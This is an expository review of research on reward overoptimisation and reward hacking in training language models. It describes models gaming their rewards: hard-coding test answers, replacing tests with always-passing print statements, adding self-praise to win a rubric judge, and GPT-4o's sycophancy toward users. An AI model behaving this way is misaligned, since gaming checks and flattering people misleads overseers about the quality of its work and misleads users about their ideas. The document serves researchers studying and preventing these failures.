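At d = 4 with R = 0.80 and s = −0.6, these give β = 0.2 and α = 1, which puts the peak at 2.5. The estimate tolerates some noise, since a measured slope of −0.5 or −0.7 would still put the peak between 2.4 and 2.6. The team can therefore use local measurements to guide a large change in search strength, provided that the form of the curve is known and the reward model stays the same. A new reward model has new coefficients, so the team has to measure again or rely on a trend in the coefficients.

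### A nat under different optimisers

The KL slopes from best-of-n don't carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL both to reach its peak and to decline from it. In best-of-n, KL grows only logarithmically with n. In PPO without a penalty, each step starts from the policy the last step produced, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

KL divergence measures any change in the policy, whether or not the reward model responds to it. A policy could switch to British spelling and increase its KL divergence without gaining proxy or gold reward. A small, well-aimed change could also alter the policy's behaviour a great deal while keeping KL divergence low.

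When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, but reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy reward for the same early gain in gold reward, and its gold reward peaked higher. For a team that switches optimisers, proxy reward may still be a better rough guide than KL to how far it can safely optimise.

In these PPO experiments, the KL penalty and the number of training steps were two ways of setting the KL the policy reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but the gold reward at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. An analyst who gave the penalty and the training length separate blame shares would be treating one cause as two.

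The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores without improving the policy. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their choice of hyperparameters, so a team shouldn't assume that its own KL penalty does nothing more than early stopping.

### More data, larger reward models and larger policies

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. A model that guesses has a test loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, and training on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times only reduced it to 0.684 and didn't raise the gold reward at all, so the improvement at 8,000 came from the additional comparisons rather than longer training.

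The threshold can make one-at-a-time tests misleading. A team with 500 comparisons that buys another 500 will probably see no benefit and may conclude that data isn't the problem. Larger reward models didn't need much less data than small ones to cross the threshold. The researchers note that this finding contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results, so it may be a peculiarity of the setup.

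Above the threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, and larger reward models generally improved faster. But α and β varied less regularly with data than with reward-model size. Aouad and colleagues address this gap with a joint law for data and KL.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this. If the relationship were reliable, a team could compare the value of more data and a larger reward model by measuring which reduced the test loss more per dollar, without training any policies.

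The researchers also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too, although the researchers had thought the larger policy might exploit the reward model faster. A KL budget tuned on the smaller policy would have been nearly right for the larger one.

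This is encouraging for local guidance because an optimal setting can stay optimal after a fivefold increase in policy size. But two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues cite work that found abrupt phase transitions in other environments.

### Collecting new comparisons between rounds

Developers often repeat the whole process. They optimise the policy for a while, collect comparisons of its new responses, train a new reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict how much this should help. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is

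k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term, βd log k, is the gain over a single round, and it implies diminishing returns. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The gains shrink because the total distance is fixed, so adding rounds makes each one shorter. If every round could reach its own peak, the same assumptions would give k times the gold reward of one round, with no diminishing returns. The researchers say the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, and they left the assumptions for others to test.

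In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, the current policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. They then trained a new proxy, ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty, and measured gold reward on 2,000 other instructions. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

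Repeating the process helped. In the first round, gold reward collapsed and became negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats, which best-of-n would need e^201 samples to reach. When the researchers restarted the policy in every round, gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high KL. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration.

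The size of the gain depended heavily on what the researchers did with old comparisons. They tried three options:

| Comparisons used to train the new proxy | Number in round four | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| only the newest | 1,000 | much better than round one |
| a sample from all rounds | 1,000 | slightly better than only the newest |
| all comparisons so far | 4,000 | best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |

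The first two options use the same number of comparisons as round one, so their improvement must come from labelling the policy's more recent responses. Pooling also increases the amount of data, but the experiment doesn't show how much that would have helped alone, because the team didn't test collecting all 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy. The team also started with only 1,000 comparisons, which is below the threshold that Gao and colleagues saw in their models. If a similar threshold applies here, pooling may have helped unusually much, and a lab with a million comparisons should expect a smaller improvement.

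The starting point of each round mattered even more. Restarting from the original policy every time was the most reliable choice, while continuing from the last round's policy went badly. Once a policy had overoptimised, a better reward model didn't fix it, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had too little variety left for training to select from. Averaging the weights from the start and end of the previous round led to steady improvement, but it couldn't recover the worst seeds either.

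These results agree only loosely with the formula βd log k. The gains did shrink, but the formula's assumptions failed in each version of the experiment. When the policy restarts, the distances don't add up. When the team pools its data, the new reward models are better than the old ones, so β shouldn't stay constant. Continuing from the last policy comes closest to the process the formula describes, and it gave the worst results. This doesn't clearly refute the formula, which divides a fixed distance among the rounds, because Wolf and colleagues trained for the full 6,000 steps each time and often went past the peak. They recommend early stopping for teams that continue from an earlier policy.

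The failure to recover means that marginal effects also depend on the policy a team starts from. The analysis so far treats gold reward as a function of the current lever settings, but two teams with the same reward model and KL penalty can get different results if one starts from an overoptimised policy. "Tighten the KL budget" must therefore mean restarting training or going back to a checkpoint from before the decline. A team that keeps training the damaged policy under a stricter budget is making a different change from the one whose effect it measured.

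Wolf and colleagues also tried reusing old reward models instead of old data. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models did about as well as using only the newest one. With 160-million-parameter proxies, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling all the data. So a team that tested these methods only on small reward models would have underestimated their value for larger ones.

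### Several reward models instead of one

Combining reward models is an older idea in the single-round setting. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed. They flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then tried three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

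average − λ × variance

The ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, using 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation. The plain average still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, because one reward model that gives a response far too high a score can pull up the average.

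The PPO results show a strong interaction between the ensemble and the KL penalty. With a single reward model and noisy labels, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which made the policy perform noticeably worse. With either cautious rule, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. A team that tuned its penalty with one reward model, then added four more without retuning, would have a penalty about twenty times too strong and might wrongly conclude that the ensemble had achieved little. The evidence for the exact numbers is thin, since the main PPO comparison used three seeds and most of the others used one.

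The value of another reward model also depends on how similar its errors are to those of the existing ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives the variance of the average error for J reward models as

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

where σ² is the error variance of each model and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of its original value. Another five reduce it only to 55%, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%. The remaining errors are common to all the models. Disagreement doesn't reveal them, so a penalty on variance can't remove them, and a developer needs an outside measure of quality to find them.

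The same paper proves that, under its assumptions, the expected amount by which an ensemble overrates the response it selects from n samples grows no faster than √(log n), apart from a constant offset. Increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 raises this limit by 26%. Replacing one model with five whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 lowers it by 23%, which nearly cancels the increase. These figures describe only an upper bound, but a similar calculation could help a team judge whether a larger ensemble will offset the effect of stronger search. Models that share their data and pretraining, like the five in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, probably have highly correlated errors.

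### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested direct preference optimisation and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The experiments used policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL penalty. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged the policy's summary better than the one in the data set, instead of by gold reward.

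With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Under a weak penalty, the policies usually did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The reinforcement-learning law from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n law with an added constant, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the general shape of the curve but doesn't favour either law.

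A small example in the paper shows how a policy can go wrong even without a reward model to exploit. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The training objective requires only that the policy treat the first two responses equally. A policy that gives each of them half the probability meets this requirement, but so does one that always produces the third response, which appears in neither comparison.

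In direct methods, the policy's own probabilities imply a reward for every response, so researchers can check how often this implied reward agrees with the preference labels. Within each model size, this accuracy had no clear relationship with the win rate, which suggests that such a simple check may not be able to replace a full test. A team that ranked its levers by their effect on accuracy could easily choose the wrong one.

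Newer work has looked for direct methods that tolerate a weak penalty. In the experiments in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), all but one of the earlier methods still overoptimised at a penalty strength of 0.01. The paper's method, which reweights the training examples, avoided the decline and stayed at a much lower KL. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies ensembles to direct methods by training several models and using the lowest of their implied rewards, much like the worst-case rule of Coste and colleagues. If these methods work as intended, they change the slope of the KL lever, so a team that adopts one should measure that slope again.

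Policy size had a different effect here than in the original experiment, where Gao and colleagues found that it barely changed the location of the peak. The 1-billion-parameter policy drifted much further from its starting point under the same penalties and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was less prone to overoptimise, and hardly did so with one of the three methods. Smaller policies also relied more on simple features such as length.

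The results may be compatible, because in a direct method the policy also serves as the reward model. Making the policy larger therefore makes the reward model larger too, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models reduce overoptimisation. If this explanation is right, increasing "policy size" is a different intervention in the two pipelines, and its marginal effect in one is weak evidence of its effect in the other.

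## Experiments that change model scale and training recipe

When Gao and colleagues (2022) made their policy five times larger, gold reward still peaked at almost the same KL. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported cases in which larger policies switched to a different and much worse behaviour.

They trained small neural networks from scratch in four simulations, covering road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulations, each with a plausible mistake. One COVID proxy, for instance, counted infections and the severity of social distancing but left out the political cost. They then varied the number of parameters in the policy by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

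Under five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the policy grew. Under four of those five, it dropped abruptly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

### The car that stopped merging

One of the abrupt drops happened in a simulation of cars joining a busy road from a ramp. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller policies steered the joining car into the traffic, which slowed the others slightly, while larger policies stopped it on the ramp.

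An invented example shows why stopping earns more proxy reward. Suppose 19 cars are travelling along the road at 30 metres per second and a twentieth is waiting on the ramp. If it joins, all 20 cars slow to 27 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the average speed is (19 × 30 + 0)/20, or 28.5 metres per second. Suppose also that the road is 2,700 metres long and the simulation ends after 600 seconds. If the last car joins, every journey takes 100 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 journeys take 90 seconds but it waits for all 600, so the average journey time rises to 115.5 seconds.

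A team working below the threshold would have no warning of this. Every policy it can train near its operating point merges, and a slightly larger one may merge more smoothly, which raises the average speed and shortens journeys, so the slope of true reward with respect to policy size is positive. But that slope contains no information about stopping, because the measured policies differ only in how well they merge. More seeds would make the slope more precise without fixing this, and second derivatives have the same problem. The best-of-n law is easier to extrapolate because its harmful term already bends the curve before the peak.

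Other obvious checks can fail too. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 simulated episodes per policy. It was strongly positive in most cases, including some where the policy exploited the proxy. When they let the traffic policy control acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same, so a team watching only the proxy would have missed the decline.

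They suggest comparing each new policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people have already checked. The detectors they tried were unreliable, and each did little better than chance on at least one task. Their policies were tiny by current standards and they designed the proxies to be wrong, so we can't infer much from four transitions in nine about how often language models behave like this. But the traffic case shows that slopes don't always carry over to a larger policy.

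### Sign, ranking and size

Teams often measure effects on a small model because they can't afford many runs of the large one. They need different findings to hold for the large model depending on the decision they face. The sign of an effect is enough to decide whether to raise or lower a setting. Choosing between settings requires the ranking of their effects, and deciding whether a change is worth making, or how far to take it, requires the size of the effect.

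Suppose that on a small model, a tighter KL budget recovers 0.08 units of gold reward and more data recovers 0.02. If the figures for the large model are 0.01 and 0.03, the signs are the same but the ranking is reversed. If they are 0.04 and 0.01, each effect is halved but the ranking is the same, so a team relying on the small model would still choose the better change, provided both changes take equal resources. The ranking can also stay the same when a sign changes. If the figures are 0.01 and −0.02, tightening the KL budget is still the better change, but collecting more data now lowers gold reward.

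### Predicting onset from a smaller model

Most of the 2026 experiments with language models record when hacking becomes widespread rather than how much it lowers gold reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines hacking onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit a loophole. If a run never reaches that threshold, its last step is recorded as the onset.

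The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on programming problems from the website LeetCode. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check. In most runs, the weaker check was a test function that the model could write itself. In a smaller set of runs, it was the examples printed in the problem, so a program could pass by hard-coding their answers.

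The data set contains 325 runs using 33 recipes. A recipe is a starting model, an ordered set of prompts, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. The runs produced more than 19.3 million responses and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

All of them used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The strength of the reinforcement depends on

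a = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one response in a group of 16 finds the loophole and the other 15 earn only the points for compiling, a is 3.9 for that response. If eight find it, a is 1 for each of them. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare hack when it first appears.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that ignores the model's parameters. For each prompt it stores only the probabilities that a response is correct, is a hack, or is neither. At each simulated step, it takes the prompts that the recipe schedules, draws the behaviour of as many responses as the recipe prescribes, calculates a for each one, and updates the probabilities:

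new state ∝ α × old state + β

α strengthens or weakens tendencies a prompt already has, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the responses just drawn. The update covers every prompt, including those outside the current batch, because learning to hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The simulator learns the strength of these influences from real runs.

In practice the simulator applies the update on a logarithmic scale. It gives each behaviour an offset Δ, which starts at zero and multiplies the behaviour's initial odds relative to "neither" by e^Δ. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the rule is

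new Δ = (1 + ηA) × old Δ + ηb

where η follows the learning rate, and A and b play the parts of α and β.

For example, take a prompt where 2% of the initial responses are hacks, 38% are correct and 60% are neither, and suppose only the offset for hacking changes. At offsets of 1, 2, 3 and 4, hacks make up 5%, 13%, 29% and 53% of responses. They reach half just before an offset of 4, but a straight line through the values at offsets 0 and 1 would put that point at about 15. The simulator can predict this more accurately than a slope because its update rule includes the curvature.

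For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted onset for eight recipes on the 4B model without using any 4B training runs, though they sampled responses from the untrained 4B model to set the initial probabilities. The simulator produced 100 trajectories for each recipe.

For comparison, they trained the 4B model ten times with each recipe, repeatedly split each set of ten runs randomly in half, and used one half to predict the median onset of the other.

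| Prediction for the 4B recipes from | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| simulator fitted to 0.6B runs | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| five real 4B runs per recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

One of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, gave an error of exactly zero for both methods. This would happen if none of its runs reached onset, since all of them would then get the same final step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

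A simulator fitted to a smaller model can predict onset better than real runs of the right model with the right recipe, probably because real onsets vary a lot between seeds and a median of five is noisy. This noise also makes it hard to measure marginal effects on onset directly. If two sets of five runs with the same recipe typically differ by a quarter, a team that tries two recipes five times each can't attribute a difference of that size to the recipe. The simulator had almost no advantage for a more cautious target, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset.

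It was also much cheaper. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the 4B model took about 49.

### What moved the onset

A policy's hacking rate before training did not determine its onset, the step at which hacking took over. Some policies that hacked more often before training reached onset later than others that had hardly hacked. The same initial policy could also reach onset at very different steps under different training recipes. A team that ranked its starting models by how often they hack could therefore pick one that reaches onset sooner than the alternatives.

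Sampling more responses per prompt could make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that, as with best-of-n, a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training then reinforces. Engineers usually think of the number of responses as a way to improve the gradient estimate, so they might not consider that it could affect hacking.

The order of the prompts also mattered. The researchers used the simulator to choose four promising orders, then trained real models on them. On average, these models reached onset 96.6% later than models trained on four baseline orders, and before onset they had a 4.7% relative advantage in correct solutions without hacking. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

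The abstract describes this as training for 96.6% longer "without hacking", which is too strong because, by definition, almost half of the responses can be hacks before onset. The 96.6% is also relative to the average of the four baselines, including one that deliberately puts the most hackable prompts first and another that starts with easy problems and reached onset earlier than many of the alternatives, so a team that already shuffles its prompts may gain less.

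The experiment leaves several kinds of transfer untested. The 0.6B and 4B runs used the same pool of prompts, so the simulator had already learned how hacking spreads among those problems. The researchers knew both loopholes in advance and could label every hack. All the models belonged to one family, and the experiment tested only one change in scale.

Deng and colleagues applied a fitted simulator to the large model, rather than slopes measured on the small one, such as the effect of an extra response per prompt. The simulator already represents how the number of responses and the learning rate affect training, and it starts from the large model's own behaviour. A team could use it to calculate new marginal effects at the new operating point, much as they could by differentiating the best-of-n law. If the larger model developed a behaviour outside the three categories, the simulator would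 not capture it, a limitation it shares with the slope in the traffic example.

### Loopholes that take longer to find

A short pilot run can miss hacking completely. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in which a language model acts as the judge and scores responses against a written list of criteria. They added a known bias to the judge:

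proxy reward = judge's score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the response has some irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two tasks with four different features. They placed onset at the step where the feature had become common among high-scoring responses and the proxy reward had clearly diverged from the judge's original score. The table lists these steps.

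| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| certain words | 116 | 91 |
| phrases of blessing | no hacking | 68 |
| praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| a fixed format | 301 | no hacking |

A 100-step pilot would have revealed hacking in only two of the eight settings. Whether two of the features led to hacking at all depended on the task, at least in runs of this length.

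The researchers link early onset to features that already correlate with good answers. For the first 60 steps, they divided a feature's odds among successful responses by its odds among unsuccessful ones. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and the latest onsets. They say lower ratios go with later onsets at every bonus size they tried, but their figures don't fully support that. At α = 1.0, the format bonus had a ratio of 0.95 and an onset at step 262, while the word bonus on health questions had a lower ratio, 0.87, but an earlier onset, at step 70. The order is also wrong at α = 0.3. The ratio may be a useful clue, but it isn't reliable enough to rank loopholes.

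Raising the bonus α from 0.3 to 1.0 made onset earlier in both settings where it was varied, but by very different amounts. Onset moved from step 133 to step 70 (47% earlier) for words on health questions, and from step 316 to step 262 (17% earlier) for format on instruction following.

Hacking also spread at different speeds once it started. In the format runs, the share of responses with the feature took about 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. In the health runs with the word bonus, it went from 20% to 60% in fewer than 30 steps. When asked directly, the model could produce the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger model would probably find the format easier, so difficulty might slow hacking less at larger scales. This is a guess, because the experiments used only one model size.

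### Easier problems in two models

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion) permission to overwrite the tests for LeetCode problems. In roughly the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own code failed. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this soon became their main behavior. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model.

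Local measurements taken during the middle phase would be misleading. Anyone who estimated the trend in hacking between steps 10 and 25 would have seen it falling and might have stopped worrying.

Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. This prevented Phi-4-mini from returning to hacking, and the model kept solving problems. Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, solved fewer problems and still returned to hacking.

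A second experiment gave more consistent results. The researchers capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update and lowered the cap in stages from 50 to 10. In both models, successful hacking began earlier when the cap was lower. This suggests that problem difficulty matters mainly because it affects how much reward the model can earn without hacking. A team might get better transfer to a new model by measuring how often it solves its problems than by copying the mix of problem difficulties used for an old one.

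This may also explain an apparent conflict with the prompt-order experiment, in which starting with easy problems tended to hasten onset. Wu and Tang removed the hard problems, whereas an easy-first order moves them to the end. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions then become rare and compete less with any hack the model has already found. Either change could be described as making the task easier, but they may have opposite effects.

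### The same reward change from 2 to 32 billion parameters

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover the widest range of model scales in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four Qwen3-VL models, which accept images and text, to decide whether a question about an image was safe to answer. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. Another also matched keywords with a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for visual evidence. A much larger model then judged whether each response was reward hacking. The table gives the percentage of responses to clearly labelled questions that it judged to be reward hacking.

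| Policy size | Outcome only | Answer matching | Answer and evidence matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Adding answer matching reduced hacking at every scale, but by much less at 8B and 32B than in the smaller models. The reduction was 17.1 percentage points at 2B, 16.6 at 4B, 4.6 at 8B and 6.4 at 32B. A team that used the 2B result to predict the effect at 32B would have expected nearly three times the actual reduction.

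The forecast looks better in other units. The reduction was 40% of the original hacking rate at 2B and 35% at 32B, although it was only 24% at 8B. The judge also rated each response against one from before reinforcement learning, and answer matching improved the average rating by 1.19 points at 2B and 0.86 at 32B. The effect shrank much less on this scale than in percentage points of hacking. A team has to choose the outcome it cares about before concluding whether an effect has carried over.

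The evidence check made hacking more common by 2.2 to 3.4 points at every scale from 2B to 32B, so both the sign and the approximate size of its effect were stable. A response could pass the check by mentioning objects without using the image properly.

On questions about charts, a similar evidence reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers checked the evidence with a vision-language model instead of keywords, and they attribute the change of sign to the more reliable checker. Their explanation is plausible, but the task also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the checker's effect.

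The table also shows that, leaving costs aside, a larger model is the better choice at first but a better reward is the better choice later. For the 2B model with the outcome-only reward, moving to an 8B model reduces hacking by 23.5 points, and adding answer matching reduces it by 17.1. For the 8B model, another fourfold increase in size reduces hacking by only 0.8 points, while answer matching reduces it by 4.6. All of these results depend on the judgement of one large model from the same broad family, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may affect the rates.

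### Rankings of algorithms and recipes

The same researchers compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms under a deliberately absurd reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for anything else. GRPO had hacking rates between 48% and 53% at all three model scales, and RLOO had rates of 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. A team that chose its algorithm at 2B would have rejected both RLOO, which still had the highest rate at 8B, and DAPO, which had the lowest.

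Reversals also occur in experiments not designed to provoke hacking. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms at four scales up to 7 billion parameters, in about 240 runs. The best algorithm changed with the scale, the task and how strictly the test matched answers. The order of the broader factors was clearer. Model scale made a difference of about 50 percentage points, the general type of training about 10, and variants of the loss function about 1. Small differences are the easiest to reverse, so it makes sense that the ranking of similar algorithms was less stable than the gap between major choices. Lewontin's warning applies here too, because the importance of scale partly reflects the wide range of model sizes compared.

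A ranking can also change when the model stays the same and the training budget grows. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this in a project that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their reward was whether a mathematical answer was correct, so their results concern ordinary performance and don't measure proxy failure. They described the pass rate after C hours of computation by

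pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the initial pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Two hypothetical recipes both start from a pass rate of 0.20 with B equal to 1. The quick recipe has a ceiling of 0.50 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 3,000 GPU-hours.

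| GPU-hours | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

At 1,000 hours the quick recipe has the higher pass rate, and the two curves have the same slope. A team that measured the pass rate and its slope there would see no reason to choose the slow recipe, which is better at any budget above 5,000 hours.

Khatri and colleagues found that this can happen with real recipes, and that methods that look better at small budgets can be worse when extrapolated to large ones. Some choices raised the ceiling; for instance, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Others, including the order of the data, mainly affected how quickly the model approached it.

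They argue that a team can avoid the mistake by fitting the whole curve to the early part of a run. In their largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance up to 100,000. They exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them makes the fits less stable. The predictions worked best for recipes that trained stably.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports a fairly cautious use of such curves. Its extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the computation in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. A curve with a ceiling and a straight line in the logarithm of computation both fitted the observed range with an average R² above 0.99. The plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budgets of most teams. A team with a small budget may therefore be unable to estimate the ceiling that determines which recipe ends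 up better.

How much a recipe choice affects performance also doesn't show how much it affects proxy failure. Data order barely affected the final pass rate in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, but in the LeetCode experiments, changing it could nearly double the time before hacking took over. A team that used only the first result might leave data order out of the settings it considers adjusting.

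### Whether one reward model suits every policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the proportion of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a more accurate reward model can be the worse choice, and that which model is better depends on the policy.

Their argument concerns reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, training has little to work with. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

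(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy, and it holds however accurate the reward model is.

For example, suppose there are three possible responses, X, Y and Z, ordered from worst to best. Two reward models rank them correctly but space the scores differently.

| | X | Y | Z | Variance for a policy that gives X or Y | Variance for a policy that gives Y or Z |
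| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2025 | 0.0025 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.2025 |

Each policy gives its two responses equally often. For the weaker policy, the variance under model 1 is 81 times as large as under model 2, so the minimum training time is about 4.3 times as long with model 2. For the stronger policy, model 2 has the advantage. The reward models are the same in both cases, and both are 100% accurate. A policy can move from the first case to the second just by improving.

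Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. With N possible responses, the less accurate model's accuracy can be as low as 2/N. A reward model that puts the best response first and all the others in reverse order has this accuracy, because it is right only about pairs that include the best response. Training can still move quickly towards that response if its score is far enough above the others.

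The proofs of these comparisons assume that each possible response has its own adjustable parameter, a much simpler setup than a language model. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same interplay between accuracy and variance. In some cases, training on a proxy with higher variance led to better performance than training directly on the true reward.

High variance does not protect against proxy failure, though. An inaccurate reward model that spreads its scores widely can quickly move the policy in a harmful direction. The results show which reward model produces faster progress, but a team still needs gold scores to find out whether that progress is real. A team can compare the variances without training anything by sampling responses from a new policy, scoring them with each candidate reward model, and putting the scores on a common scale.

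## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as a case report

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

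By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly without retraining the model, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. On April 29, it said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account with more emphasis on how several changes had combined.

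### What went into the update

OpenAI usually tests many small training adjustments independently, combines them in one model, and evaluates that model before launch. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, along with others that OpenAI didn't list.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

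The combined model then went through several checks:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations, such as maths, coding and chat | generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | none in the deployment process |

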